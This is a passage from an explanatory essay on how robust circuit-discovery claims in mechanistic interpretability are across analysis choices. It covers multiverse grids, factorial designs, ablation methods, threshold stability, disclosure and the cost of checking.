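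If every level of an axis has the same number of specifications, the proportional fall in the flip rate equals the share of variance in the claim that the axis explains alone. This holds in a large grid, where the flip rate is the sum of p(1 − p) over all claims. Here p is a claim's share, and p(1 − p) is the variance of a variable that is 1 for that claim and 0 otherwise. In grid A, both the fall and the share of variance are a third. The two measures can rank axes differently if the levels have unequal numbers of results, or if the analyst measures the variance of something other than the claim, such as the size of the circuit.

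### Changing one choice at a time

The method needs one run for the baseline and one for each alternative level. Mahale's axes have 7, 7, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 5 levels, so it takes

1 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 26

specifications. The alternative metrics and thresholds can reuse the baseline's connection scores, so the 26 specifications need only 21 discovery cells. With 100 prompt pairs and five steps, that is about 76,000 forward-pass units, compared with 5.5 million for all 1,540 planned cells.

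The baseline has to use an ablation operator that reads a corrupted input, because otherwise there would be no corrupted input to vary. It also has to produce a circuit. If the baseline metric were the logit difference, 23 of the 26 specifications would use that metric. If it failed to yield circuits as often as it did in Mahale's grid, only about seven of those 23 would produce a claim.

Méloux and colleagues used this design to compare settings for attribution patching. Their baseline was EAP-IG with summed scores and activations patched in from the corrupted input. They tested six variants, each changing one setting from the baseline. The table shows how much each variant's circuit for indirect objects overlapped with the baseline circuit.

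| Change from the baseline | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Median score instead of the sum | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Average activation instead of the corrupted one | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Separate average for each word position | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Gradients at the two end points only | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Plain attribution patching | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Interpolating activations instead of inputs | 0.04 | 0.04 |

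An analyst who ranked the analysis choices on GPT-2 small would stop varying the way scores are combined, because taking the median gave the same circuit. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same change on the same task gave a circuit that shared only five of the baseline's seven connections. But the Llama circuits were poor and disagreed with the full model on at least 59% of inputs, so some of the difference may be noise.

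The lowest overlap in the table, 0.02, is also misleading. Using gradients at the end points produced a Llama circuit of 448 connections, which included all seven connections in the baseline circuit. The overlap is low (7/448) because the circuits differ so much in size.

Repeating the procedure from several random baselines makes missing an interaction much less likely. For each axis, the analyst counts how often changing that axis alone changes the claim. In grid A, the claim would change for half of the baselines. With seven axes and one random change on each, 20 baselines take 20 × (1 + 7) = 160 specifications. That is enough to find an axis that often changes the claim, but not to reliably rank two axes that change it about equally often.

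### Fractional factorial designs

An analyst can also change several choices in each run, following a pattern that lets them separate the effects afterwards. Seven choices with two options each have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and a *fractional factorial design* runs a carefully chosen subset of them.

The smallest such design for seven axes has eight runs. The analyst labels the two levels of each axis − and +, writes out all eight combinations of three axes, and multiplies those columns together to get the settings for the other four. TIBCO's *How to Read the Aliases of Main Effects & Interactions Spreadsheet* uses this standard construction.

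| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 = 1×2 | 5 = 1×3 | 6 = 2×3 | 7 = 1×2×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |

The effect of an axis is the average result of its four + runs minus the average of its four − runs. Changing one choice at a time would also take eight runs, but each effect would be estimated from only two of them. If the results contain independent random noise, the variance of each estimated effect in the factorial design is a quarter of what it would be if choices were changed one at a time.

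The drawback is that column 4 equals the product of columns 1 and 2. If axes 1 and 2 matter only in combination, their joint effect looks exactly like an effect of axis 4. Statisticians call these two effects *confounded*. In this design, each axis is confounded with three interactions between pairs of other axes. Stat-Ease, which makes software for designing experiments, warns that people who test seven factors in eight runs often overlook this.

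In a patching study, the eight-run design could reverse the ranking of the choices. Suppose axis 1 is the ablation operator, axis 2 the corrupted input and axis 4 the metric, and the outcome is the size of the circuit. In Mahale's grid, the interaction between operator and corrupted input explained most of the variance in size, and the metric explained hardly any. If the two levels chosen on each axis followed the same pattern, the effect of that interaction would appear in the eight-run design as an effect of the metric.

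More runs separate more effects. MathWorks' *Fractional Factorial Designs* describes this with a design's *resolution*, written in Roman numerals.

| Runs | Resolution | What the design can separate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | III | Single axes from one another, but not from interactions between pairs |
| 16 | IV | Single axes from pairs, but not all pairs from one another |
| 64 | VII | All single axes and all pairs |
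| 128 | Full grid | Every combination |

The 16-run design includes all combinations of four axes and sets the other three by 5 = 1×2×3, 6 = 1×2×4 and 7 = 1×3×4. The 21 pairs of axes fall into seven groups of three, and the interactions within each group are confounded. For example, the interaction between axes 1 and 2 is confounded with those between 3 and 5 and between 4 and 6. An analyst who finds a large effect for that group needs further runs to tell which pair causes it.

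For patching, a fractional design makes more sense when it covers only the choices that require a new search. Mahale's grid has five of these: the discovery objective, operator, corrupted input, prompt variant and seed. If each has two levels, coded −1 and +1, and the fifth is set to the product of the other four, 16 discovery cells are enough to estimate the effects of all five choices and all ten pairs separately, provided that combinations of three or more choices have little effect. The analyst can then apply every metric and threshold in each cell, which gives 192 specifications for about 58,000 forward-pass units, fewer than the 26 single changes would take.

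Limiting each axis to two levels can hide problems. If the analyst picks two of seven operators and they behave alike, the choice of operator will look unimportant. On a numerical axis, the problem may appear only between the chosen levels. Méloux and colleagues corrupted inputs with random noise at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5 and found that the overlap between circuits varied most at about 0.2. An analyst who tested only 0.01 and 5 would have missed this.

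The eight-run design also needs a result from every run, because it estimates seven effects and an average. If each run independently had a 48% chance of producing a circuit, as in Mahale's grid, all eight would succeed less than 1% of the time. An analyst could avoid missing results by choosing an outcome that exists for every run, such as the percentage of the 200 highest-scoring connections that lie in the late layers.

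### Different rankings for the claim and the circuit

Mahale calculated the flip rate that remains when all analysts use the same level of one axis. Without fixing anything, it was 0.732.

| Axis fixed | Remaining flip rate | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | 0.594 | 0.138 |
| Ablation operator | 0.701 | 0.030 |
| Discovery objective | 0.702 | 0.030 |
| Threshold | 0.707 | 0.025 |
| Corrupted input | 0.709 | 0.022 |
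| Prompt variant | 0.723 | 0.008 |
| Seed | 0.731 | 0.001 |

The metric matters most, but fixing it still leaves the flip rate at almost three times Mahale's limit of 0.20. The reductions from fixing each of the seven axes separately add up to only 0.25, whereas fixing all of them at once would bring the flip rate to zero, because only one specification would remain. Roughly two-thirds of the disagreement therefore comes from combinations of choices. This is only an estimate, because the discarded specifications left the grid unbalanced.

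The imbalance also affects the flip rate of 0.59 for the metric, which is an average over all pairs of specifications with the same metric. Comprehensiveness yielded many more claims than the other metrics, so it accounts for more than three-quarters of those pairs. Since the flip rate can't exceed about 0.89, the rate within comprehensiveness must be at least 0.51. We can infer little about the other three metrics from the average. If a regulator required the logit difference, the flip rate might be much lower than 0.59, or higher.

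The ranking changes when the outcome is circuit size, which Mahale measured as the number of connections on a logarithmic scale. The interaction between the operator and the corrupted input explained 78.8% of the variance, the operator alone 4.4% and the threshold 4.1%. The metric, which did most to determine the claim, explained only 0.7%. Another 11.5% was unexplained.

A ranking is valid only for the outcome used to produce it. An analyst who ranked the axes by their effect on size could leave the metric out of a short report about layers, even though the metric is the most important choice for that outcome.

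Mahale argues that a standards body relying on the size ranking would fix the ablation operator and remove almost none of the disagreement. That is true if it fixes only the operator, but the size ranking points to the operator and the corrupted input together, and the table doesn't show what fixing both would do. Grid B shows that two axes can jointly cause all the disagreement even though each appears harmless when fixed separately. Anyone with the stored results could calculate the flip rate for the pair without running the model again.

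### Circuit size

Circuit size affected Mahale's flip rate more than any of the seven axes did. Among pairs of circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate was 0.27. The threshold rule selects one of ten sizes after the search, and the selected size depends on the other choices, so size isn't itself an analysis choice in this grid.

Size matters so much partly because the claim itself describes it, and partly because small circuits were mostly late and large ones mostly early.

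The flip rate of 0.27 is an average over circuit sizes with very different flip rates. Pairs of ten-connection circuits make up 53% of the same-size pairs and have a flip rate of 0.45. Pairs of 10,000-connection circuits make up another 36% and have a flip rate of zero. Excluding the two largest sizes, where every circuit leads to the same claim, raises the overall flip rate to 0.45. For individual sizes from 20 to 2,000 connections, the flip rate ranges from 0.34 to 0.58.

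Comparing circuits that happened to reach the same size is also different from requiring that size. Only 199 specifications selected a circuit of 200 connections, and their flip rate was 0.51. If everyone had to report the 200 highest-scoring connections, thousands more specifications would produce circuits of that size, including many that had yielded no acceptable circuit, and their flip rate could be quite different. To find out, an analyst would have to make size an axis, replace the threshold rule with a fixed number of connections, and report how well each circuit performs.

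### Why the choice of prompts seems harmless in one study

Mahale ranks the seed last, yet Méloux and colleagues found large changes in circuits when they resampled prompts. These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things.

The bootstrap overlap of 0.56 is an average over three models and three tasks. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the model and task that Mahale studied, the overlap was 0.67. A circuit there had about 20 connections, and two circuits of 20 have an overlap of 0.67 if they share 16. If 15 of the 20 were in the late layers and four of those were replaced with early ones, 11 would remain. The circuit would still be mainly late, but a claim that it included one of the four lost connections would fail.

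Mahale also used the seeds to draw new prompts instead of resampling the same ones. When Méloux and colleagues generated new data sets for this model and task, the overlap was 0.88. The perfect overlap for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small is less impressive than it looks, because every circuit consisted of the same single connection.

But the fall of 0.001 shows only that no seed consistently favours a particular claim. New prompts could still change claims often. Suppose the prompts determined the claim by a separate coin toss in every specification. Two specifications would disagree half the time whether or not they shared a seed, so fixing the seed wouldn't lower the flip rate. To measure how often new prompts change a claim, the analyst has to compare specifications that are identical except for the seed.

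A short report about a layer band can therefore use a fixed set of prompts only after making that comparison. A report that names individual connections always needs resampling.

### When the ablation method changes the question

Some choices matter because they change what a circuit is supposed to do. In 2024, Miller and colleagues showed this for ablation, which switches off parts of a model. They listed six choices in any ablation test, including the size of the parts, the replacement value and whether to switch off the circuit or everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

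For the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, replacing activations with averages gave higher scores than replacing them with activations from other individual sentences. Computing the averages from more sentences raised the scores further. The number of sentences is easy to overlook because a paper may report only that it used mean ablation.

Miller and colleagues then examined a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit was known. The program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Whether this connection counts as part of the circuit depends on the test, because replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, while setting it to zero destroys the position information.

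Earlier work treated the circuit required under zero ablation as the correct answer but searched for it by replacing activations with those from other inputs, which made three search methods seem to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, and patched connections instead of whole components, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that defining the best circuit for a set of prompts requires specifying the ablation method and the metric.

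Changing the ablation method can change the question being tested, so a short report shouldn't rank it against choices like the threshold when deciding what to include. The analyst should state the ablation method as part of the claim. If it isn't clear which question is the right one, the report can give a separate result for each method.

The near-zero division that Wu and colleagues identified would explain why Miller and colleagues saw scores of tens of thousands of percent for some prompts. Mahale combined ablation with six other axes and traced the effect through to the claim. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that ACDC returned different circuits when it visited the model's parts in a different order. Few analysts would list that order as a choice, and a ranking can't include an axis that nobody has recognised as one. In another of the paper's tests, 20 searches all found subnetworks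 that performed the task well, but almost no connections appeared in all 20.

### Varying the threshold because it is cheap

An analyst may be tempted to vary whichever axis takes the least compute. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, developed a method that does this for pruning thresholds. It starts with an attribution graph, a map of how features influence one another and the model's answer on a single prompt. The features come from a kind of sparse dictionary called a cross-layer transcoder. The analyst prunes the same graph under several pairs of thresholds, one for features and one for connections, and calculates

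stability of a connection = number of pruned graphs that contain it ÷ number of pruned graphs.

Connections with a stability of 1 form the consensus circuit. Parekh suggests reporting other connections with a stability of at least 0.5 as possible alternatives and rejecting the rest.

The thresholds have to be chosen carefully because, if each stricter setting keeps a subset of the connections that looser ones keep, the consensus (the connections that survive every setting) is just what survives the strictest. When Parekh used three nested settings, the consensus was identical to a single setting's circuit on all 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B. Parekh fixed this by making one threshold stricter while loosening the other. With nine such settings, the consensus matched a single setting's circuit on only eight of the 50 prompts for Gemma and none of the 20 for Llama-3.2-1B.

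All this added 0.19 seconds, or 5.5%, to the time for one attribution run. The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the set of all connections that survived at least one setting. In the nine-setting test, they retained 81% of the full graph's connection weight for Gemma and 89% for Llama. The ICML abstract of *CIRCUS* gives different figures, a circuit 28 times smaller that retains 86%. It also reports using the retained share to flag unreliable answers, which adds 16% to the compute.

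Patching gives the most direct evidence that these circuits matter. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the consensus features' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output towards that answer 57% as far as replacing every feature that survived at least one setting. Replacing random sets of features, each the same size as the consensus set, moved it 20% as far.

The consensus circuit retained more weight than circuits made of the most influential connections on 47 of 50 Gemma prompts, but this result is harder to interpret. No circuit can retain more weight than one made of the same number of heaviest connections, so Parekh must have ranked influence by some measure other than weight. The result therefore doesn't show that stability is a better guide than weight.

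The threshold may not be the right choice to vary. In Mahale's grid, holding it fixed lowered the flip rate by only 0.025, though that threshold works differently from a pruning threshold, so the figure may not apply to attribution graphs. But a circuit that is stable at every pruning threshold could still change with a new metric, a reworded prompt or a newly trained dictionary. Parekh acknowledges that stability applies only to the chosen family of thresholds.

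Méloux and colleagues varied more choices, building 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small while changing the data, the estimator, the replacement value and the pruning together. The most common connection appeared in 91.5% of the circuits, so a rule that keeps only connections found in every circuit would have kept none. About half of the 464 connections that appeared at all were in fewer than 10% of the circuits.

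Varying the threshold takes so little compute that an analyst who already has an attribution graph has little reason to skip it. But this check shouldn't replace checking the choices that require a new search or a new dictionary.

### What a short report has to disclose

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers justify their settings and disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular ones. A report that varies only some axes also has to explain why it left the others out. Readers need to know:

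- which outcome the analyst used to rank the axes, such as the layer band, the circuit's size or its individual connections;
- how the analyst ranked them, including the baseline for single changes or the confounded effects in a fractional design;
- which model, task and prompts the ranking comes from;
- the level at which each omitted axis was fixed, and why;
- how many runs at each level produced no result.

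A ranking from another task is better than none, but researchers should report where it came from. Even the same setting can mean something different in another model. Bayat Makou and colleagues list about 10,000 connections for Pythia-1b and 81,000 for Pythia-410m, which has fewer parameters but more layers and heads. A circuit of 1,000 connections therefore contains about 10% of the connections in the first model and just over 1% of those in the second.

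The analyst should preregister the ranking method along with the grid. If the ranking comes from a pilot, the report should include the pilot's results, even for axes the main analysis left out.

A small random sample can test whether the analyst was right to omit those axes. The 14-pick test for 80% agreement is enough if the omitted axes vary too. If several picks disagree, the analyst should have included more axes.

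A report on the 28 specifications that vary only the metric and the operator might read: "The circuit lay mainly in the late layers in 25 of 28 specifications. In two we found no circuit, and one gave a contrary result. We chose the metric and operator because they lowered the flip rate most in a pilot on the same task in GPT-2 small. We fixed the discovery objective, corrupted input, threshold, prompt variant and seed at the levels listed. Of 14 random specifications from the full grid, three gave a different layer band." A reader could see that the claim is fairly stable across metrics and operators, and that at least one of the fixed choices, or a combination involving one, probably still matters.

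## How much checking a claim is worth

Mahale ran 15,840 specifications to check one kind of claim about one behaviour of one small model. The argument for checking that thoroughly has four premises:

1. Some of the choices in an analysis are arbitrary.
2. The result depends on those choices.
3. Readers can't tell from a single published analysis whether it does.
4. Only running every specification would show them.

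Many analysis choices, unlike random seeds, are not arbitrary. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give an invented example in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. A hospital's model labels patient descriptions as urgent when they suggest a heart attack, and researchers use activation patching to find the components responsible, scoring each patch by the probability of the label "urgent". When auditors rescore the patches by the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent", several components that had looked important have almost no effect or the opposite effect. Probability was the wrong measure in this case, so a grid that gave both metrics equal weight would report the claim as partly supported when the original analysis contained a mistake.

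Some claims depend on the analysis choices more than others. Some dictionary features reappear in almost every training run and others in almost none, so an analyst should start with a probability that the claim is fragile rather than assume that it is.

The premise about readers is the most secure. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies, by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues, that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right but that their methods made them hard to compare. It reconciled them with a new theoretical framework. Rerunning either study across a grid of settings might never have led to that framework.

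The last premise is true only for the strongest kind of claim, that no specification disagrees. Only running the full grid can show that, and even then only for the options on the list. One valid counterexample is enough to show that a result can change, and a random sample can show that most specifications agree. The argument also doesn't account for the compute required, so it can't establish that the answer is worth it.

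### What a multiverse is for

Rohrer and colleagues distinguish three uses of a multiverse: criticising a study, persuading readers and drawing conclusions about the world. A critic can include any analysis the original researchers might plausibly have run, even if some of these analyses answer different questions. If the research question was vague enough to allow several readings, that vagueness is part of the criticism.

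In a 2017 study of birth order and personality, Rohrer used a multiverse to persuade readers. For almost every trait, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference between older and younger siblings. A multiverse persuades readers only when the results are fairly uniform and they accept the list of analyses. Researchers can also quietly drop a multiverse that doesn't help their case.

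The three are most doubtful about the last use. Trying every combination of control variables lets researchers avoid saying what causes what, and the number of analyses can create false certainty. The founding papers also differ in purpose. According to *IPMAN* (2026), which is about displaying a multiverse, Steegen and colleagues didn't intend their analysis to produce a single verdict, while Simonsohn and colleagues wanted a joint test of all specifications. Leamer's older method looks for the smallest and largest estimates.

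In a recent study, Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that many findings in political science were fragile. Auspurg traced the spread in this multiverse largely to unjustified models. Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), a notice from a University of Munich sociology group, summarises her objection that a few thoughtful models test robustness better than billions of regressions.

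Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Reply to Auspurg*, answer that researchers disagree about which models are justified. For example, researchers use different democracy indices and different sets of countries. Narrowing the list of models first may therefore exclude the disagreement that the check should explore. Ganslmeier and Vlandas add that even among Auspurg's preferred models, more than 65% of the estimates linking union membership to social spending were not statistically significant. This point is weaker, because imprecise estimates of a real effect can also fail to reach significance.

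*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) takes a middle position, recommending multiverse analysis only under causal assumptions that someone will defend. It re-examined three well-known multiverses this way. One conclusion that a result was fragile held up, another was reversed, and in the third case the instability came from specifications that the stated assumptions didn't allow.

For interpretability, the reply to Auspurg is persuasive where nobody knows which option is right, as with many ablation operators. The analyst can then run a separate grid for each question instead of choosing one. Neither side's argument requires billions of runs. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which applies the multiverse method to three cases in computational social science, finds that much of the method's value lies in showing which decisions matter, and warns against pushing it to the extreme.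 Rohrer and colleagues still consider the multiverse valuable, as long as nobody takes it too seriously.

### When another run is worth its cost

An analyst should run another specification while its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Let P be the probability that the claim is fragile, q the share of specifications that agree with it if it is, L the loss if nobody notices, and c the cost of one run, including labour. Assume that a claim that isn't fragile holds in every specification. Run number n then helps only if the claim is fragile, all the earlier runs agreed with it, and this one doesn't. The analyst should plan run n if

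P × qⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − q) × L > c.

Suppose the claim has a 30% chance of being fragile, 80% of specifications would agree with the claim even if it were fragile, and missing the fragility would be as bad as wasting 1,000 runs. The first run is worth 0.3 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 60 times the compute it uses, and each later run is worth 80% as much as the one before. The 19th is worth 1.08 times the compute it uses and the 20th only 0.86, so under the rule, checking stops after 19 runs.

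By then, the probability that the claim is fragile and the analyst has missed it has fallen from 30% to 0.4%. The expected loss is 4.3 runs, compared with 300 at the start, so running thousands more specifications could save at most 4.3 runs.

This assumes the analyst commits to all the runs in advance. Someone who does them one at a time and stops at the first disagreement should allow for 20 runs, because they reach the last one only if the first 19 all agreed.

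The table shows how many runs to plan under other assumptions, still with a 30% chance of fragility.

| Agreement if the claim is fragile | Loss of 100 runs | Loss of 1,000 runs | Loss of 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 80% | 9 | 19 | 29 |
| 95% | 8 | 53 | 98 |
| 99% | 0 | 110 | 339 |

At 80% agreement, a tenfold increase in the loss adds only ten runs, so a rough estimate of the loss is good enough. The probability of fragility matters even less, since raising it from 10% to 60% only increases the number of runs from 14 to 22. The agreement rate matters much more, because rare exceptions take many runs to find and aren't worth looking for when the loss is small.

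Rare exceptions may also do less harm. If the loss is proportional to the share of specifications that disagree, and still equals 1,000 runs at 80% agreement, the rule gives 26 runs at 95% agreement and none at 99%.

The rule can also justify a full grid. Suppose there is a 30% chance that exactly one specification in 8,000 contradicts the claim, and that this exception matters. Each run has the same small chance of finding it, so either all 8,000 are worth running or none are. Running them all is worthwhile if the loss is equivalent to more than 8,000 ÷ 0.3, or about 26,700, runs. A full grid also makes sense when the remaining specifications take almost no compute, as with the twelve that share a search in Mahale's grid.

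### Four plans for one claim

Runs usually differ in how much compute they need, especially for claims about sparse dictionaries. The following example and its compute figures are invented. The claim is that, in a model with a few billion parameters, removing one layer's features for repeated names at least halves the right name's lead over the wrong one.

| Stage | Choices | Options | GPU-hours each |
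|---|---|---|---|
| Train a dictionary | 2 bodies of text × 2 sparsity levels × 10 seeds | 40 | 20 |
| Find the features | 2 comparison sentences × 2 sets of templates × 10 prompt samples | 40 | 0.5 |
| Test the claim | 5 cut-offs × 2 orders of averaging | 10 | 0.01 |

The grid has 40 × 40 × 10 = 16,000 specifications. Running all of them takes 800 GPU-hours for dictionaries, 800 for searches and 160 for tests. Suppose that, unknown to the analyst, the claim fails in an eighth of the specifications, those that combine the second body of text, the sparser dictionary and a comparison sentence with the names swapped.

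| Plan | Runs | GPU-hours | What the analyst may write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 16,000 | 1,760 | "The claim holds in 14,000 of the 16,000 listed specifications. It fails in all 2,000 that combine the second text, the sparser dictionary and swapped names." |
| Random sample | 29 | About 435 | "The claim held in 25 of 29 specifications drawn at random from our list. With 95% confidence, it holds in at least 71% of the list." |
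| Adaptive sample | 60 | 191 | "We searched for failures and found 22 in 60 specifications, all with the second text, the sparser dictionary and swapped names. This does not show how common failures are." |
| Few axes | 400 | 44 | "With one dictionary, the claim held for every combination of prompts, comparison sentence, cut-off and averaging. We did not test other dictionaries." |

Varying only a few analysis choices takes 2.5% of the full grid's compute, but it misses the problem because its only dictionary used the first body of text. The analyst's statement is still accurate, but it would be misleading without its last sentence.

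The random sample has a 98% chance of including at least one failure. It takes a lot of compute because the 29 picks use about 21 different dictionaries, and training those accounts for 97% of the compute. The four failures in the sample all share the three relevant settings, but they may also share other settings by chance, so the analyst would need a few more runs to identify the cause.

The adaptive search uses eight dictionaries and finds the cause with less than half the compute of the random sample. That result depends on the surrogate model leading the search to the right region. With a poor surrogate, the analyst might find nothing and could report only that a search of 60 specifications found no failures.

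### A staged plan

An analyst can do better by starting with the choices that take the least compute. Suppose that failing to notice a fragile claim would waste 1,000 GPU-hours, and that each of the three stages separately has a 30% chance of making the claim fragile, with 80% agreement if it does. Under the decision rule, it is then worth running up to 39 tests that reuse stored results, 22 new searches and five new dictionaries.

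1. **Vary the choices that reuse stored results.** In the example, all ten combinations of cut-off and averaging take 0.1 GPU-hours.
2. **Sample across all the other axes that leave the dictionary unchanged.** The analyst draws 22 of the 40 searches at random, with a random cut-off and order of averaging for each. This takes about 11 GPU-hours.
3. **Train new dictionaries only if the claim depends on them.** A claim about attention heads that rests on patching alone can skip this stage. The example claim names features, so it can't.

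If the original dictionary used the first text and the less sparse setting, three of the five new dictionaries can cover the other combinations of text and sparsity. The remaining two can repeat earlier combinations with new seeds. With four searches in each new dictionary, two per comparison sentence, and all ten tests per search, this stage takes 112 GPU-hours. The whole plan takes about 123 GPU-hours, plus the 20 already spent on the original dictionary.

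This plan is certain to find the failure in the example, because it covers every combination of text, sparsity and comparison sentence. It is less reliable at finding failures that depend on the seed. If the claim failed for one seed in ten, testing five new dictionaries would miss the failure 59% of the time.

If a claim fails at an early stage, the analyst can skip the later stages and save the compute they would have used. The analyst may then narrow the claim, for instance to one comparison sentence, but should test the narrower claim on new specifications because it came from the old results.

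### Exploring, publishing and filing

In exploratory research, a fragile result may waste only a few days of follow-up work. The first stage and a few new searches are usually enough checking if the analyst describes the result as a lead.

A published claim can mislead other researchers for years, so it justifies sampling across all the axes and, where relevant, new dictionaries. Lin and Liu propose a much less demanding addition, in which authors state whether a claim is causal, name the method that supports it, list the assumptions and explain how the conclusion changes if they fail. Authors would also test at least one assumption or say what finding would count against it.

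Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind the circuit that Wang and colleagues found: the circuit contains every relevant pathway, patching doesn't activate parallel ones, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. They would test the first two. Testing assumptions can expose errors that all the specifications in a grid share. Lin and Liu accept that authors might fill sections on assumptions with boilerplate, and want reviewers to watch for it.

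Evidence filed with a regulator has to convince people who may have no means of repeating the analysis. Mahale proposes a numerical rule: a claim is fit to file at tolerance α only if

modal share ≥ 1 − α.

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of specifications must agree. In Mahale's grid, 41% agreed, and none of the six versions of the claim reached 80%. The filer would also have to report how many specifications yielded no claim at each level.

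The rule is simple to apply but needs two changes. Mahale requires the most common claim to pass the threshold, but doesn't require the filing to make that claim. A regulator should apply the threshold to the filed claim's share instead. The share also leaves out specifications that yield no claim. If only ten of 100 specifications produce a claim and nine of those agree, the filing passes at 90%. Requiring a minimum number of usable results would prevent this.

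Mahale says that measuring the share takes little compute compared with the sweep that produced the circuit, which is true for someone who has already run a grid. A company that found its circuit with a single search has no sweep to reuse, so it would need a random sample, and the regulator would have to accept a confidence bound instead of an exact share.

Lan and colleagues also want auditing standards, but they propose developing them gradually, as guidelines based on the replications, criticisms and negative results that researchers post on a public platform. The guidelines would set minimum requirements rather than serve as a definitive checklist. In their draft audit for activation patching, the auditor checks the prompts, metric and baselines and reproduces some of the results before varying the metrics, corrupted inputs, seeds and prompts.

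They answer the objection that the field is too young for standards by saying that early drafts would reveal where researchers disagree. They haven't yet tested the platform with users, and they acknowledge that exhaustive testing becomes "computationally prohibitive" for the largest models. They also dislike arbitrary thresholds, which fits poorly with a fixed 80% rule. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring every filing to report the share and letting experts judge what share is enough for a particular use.

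### A second model or task

The same money could instead go towards testing the claim in another model, which is useful only if the claim is meant to extend beyond the first model. A company that files evidence about its own system learns little from testing a different one. A researcher who writes about language models in general may learn more from a second model than from the hundredth specification in the first.

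Suppose the claim has a 30% chance of failing in the second model, one analysis there has a 50% chance of revealing the failure, and missing it would again lose 1,000 runs. That analysis is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 150 runs. If it takes as much compute as ten runs on the first model, it is worth 15 times the compute it uses. On the first model, the seventh run is worth 15.7 times the compute it uses and the eighth 12.6 times. The analyst should therefore switch to the second model after seven runs, well before reaching 19.

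Results from GPT-2 small may be a poor guide to larger models. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits varied more between data samples in the two Llama models, though some of the Llama circuits were poor. Mahale's planned replication on Pythia-160m would run 924 searches. Since about 235 randomly chosen searches may be enough to estimate the modal share, the same number of searches could cover Pythia-160m and two other models of similar size.

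A second task on the same model often takes less compute than a new model, because the analyst can reuse the dictionaries. In the invented example, ten searches on a new task would take about 5 GPU-hours, while ten on a new model would take 25, including one dictionary. But someone has to write suitable prompts for the new task, which may cost more than the compute.

Testing one specification per model isn't enough, because a failure could come from the settings instead of the model. Running the same small random sample of specifications in both models helps to separate these two causes. If the claim holds in 18 of 19 specifications in the first model and in 4 of the same 19 in the second, an unlucky choice of settings is unlikely to explain the difference.
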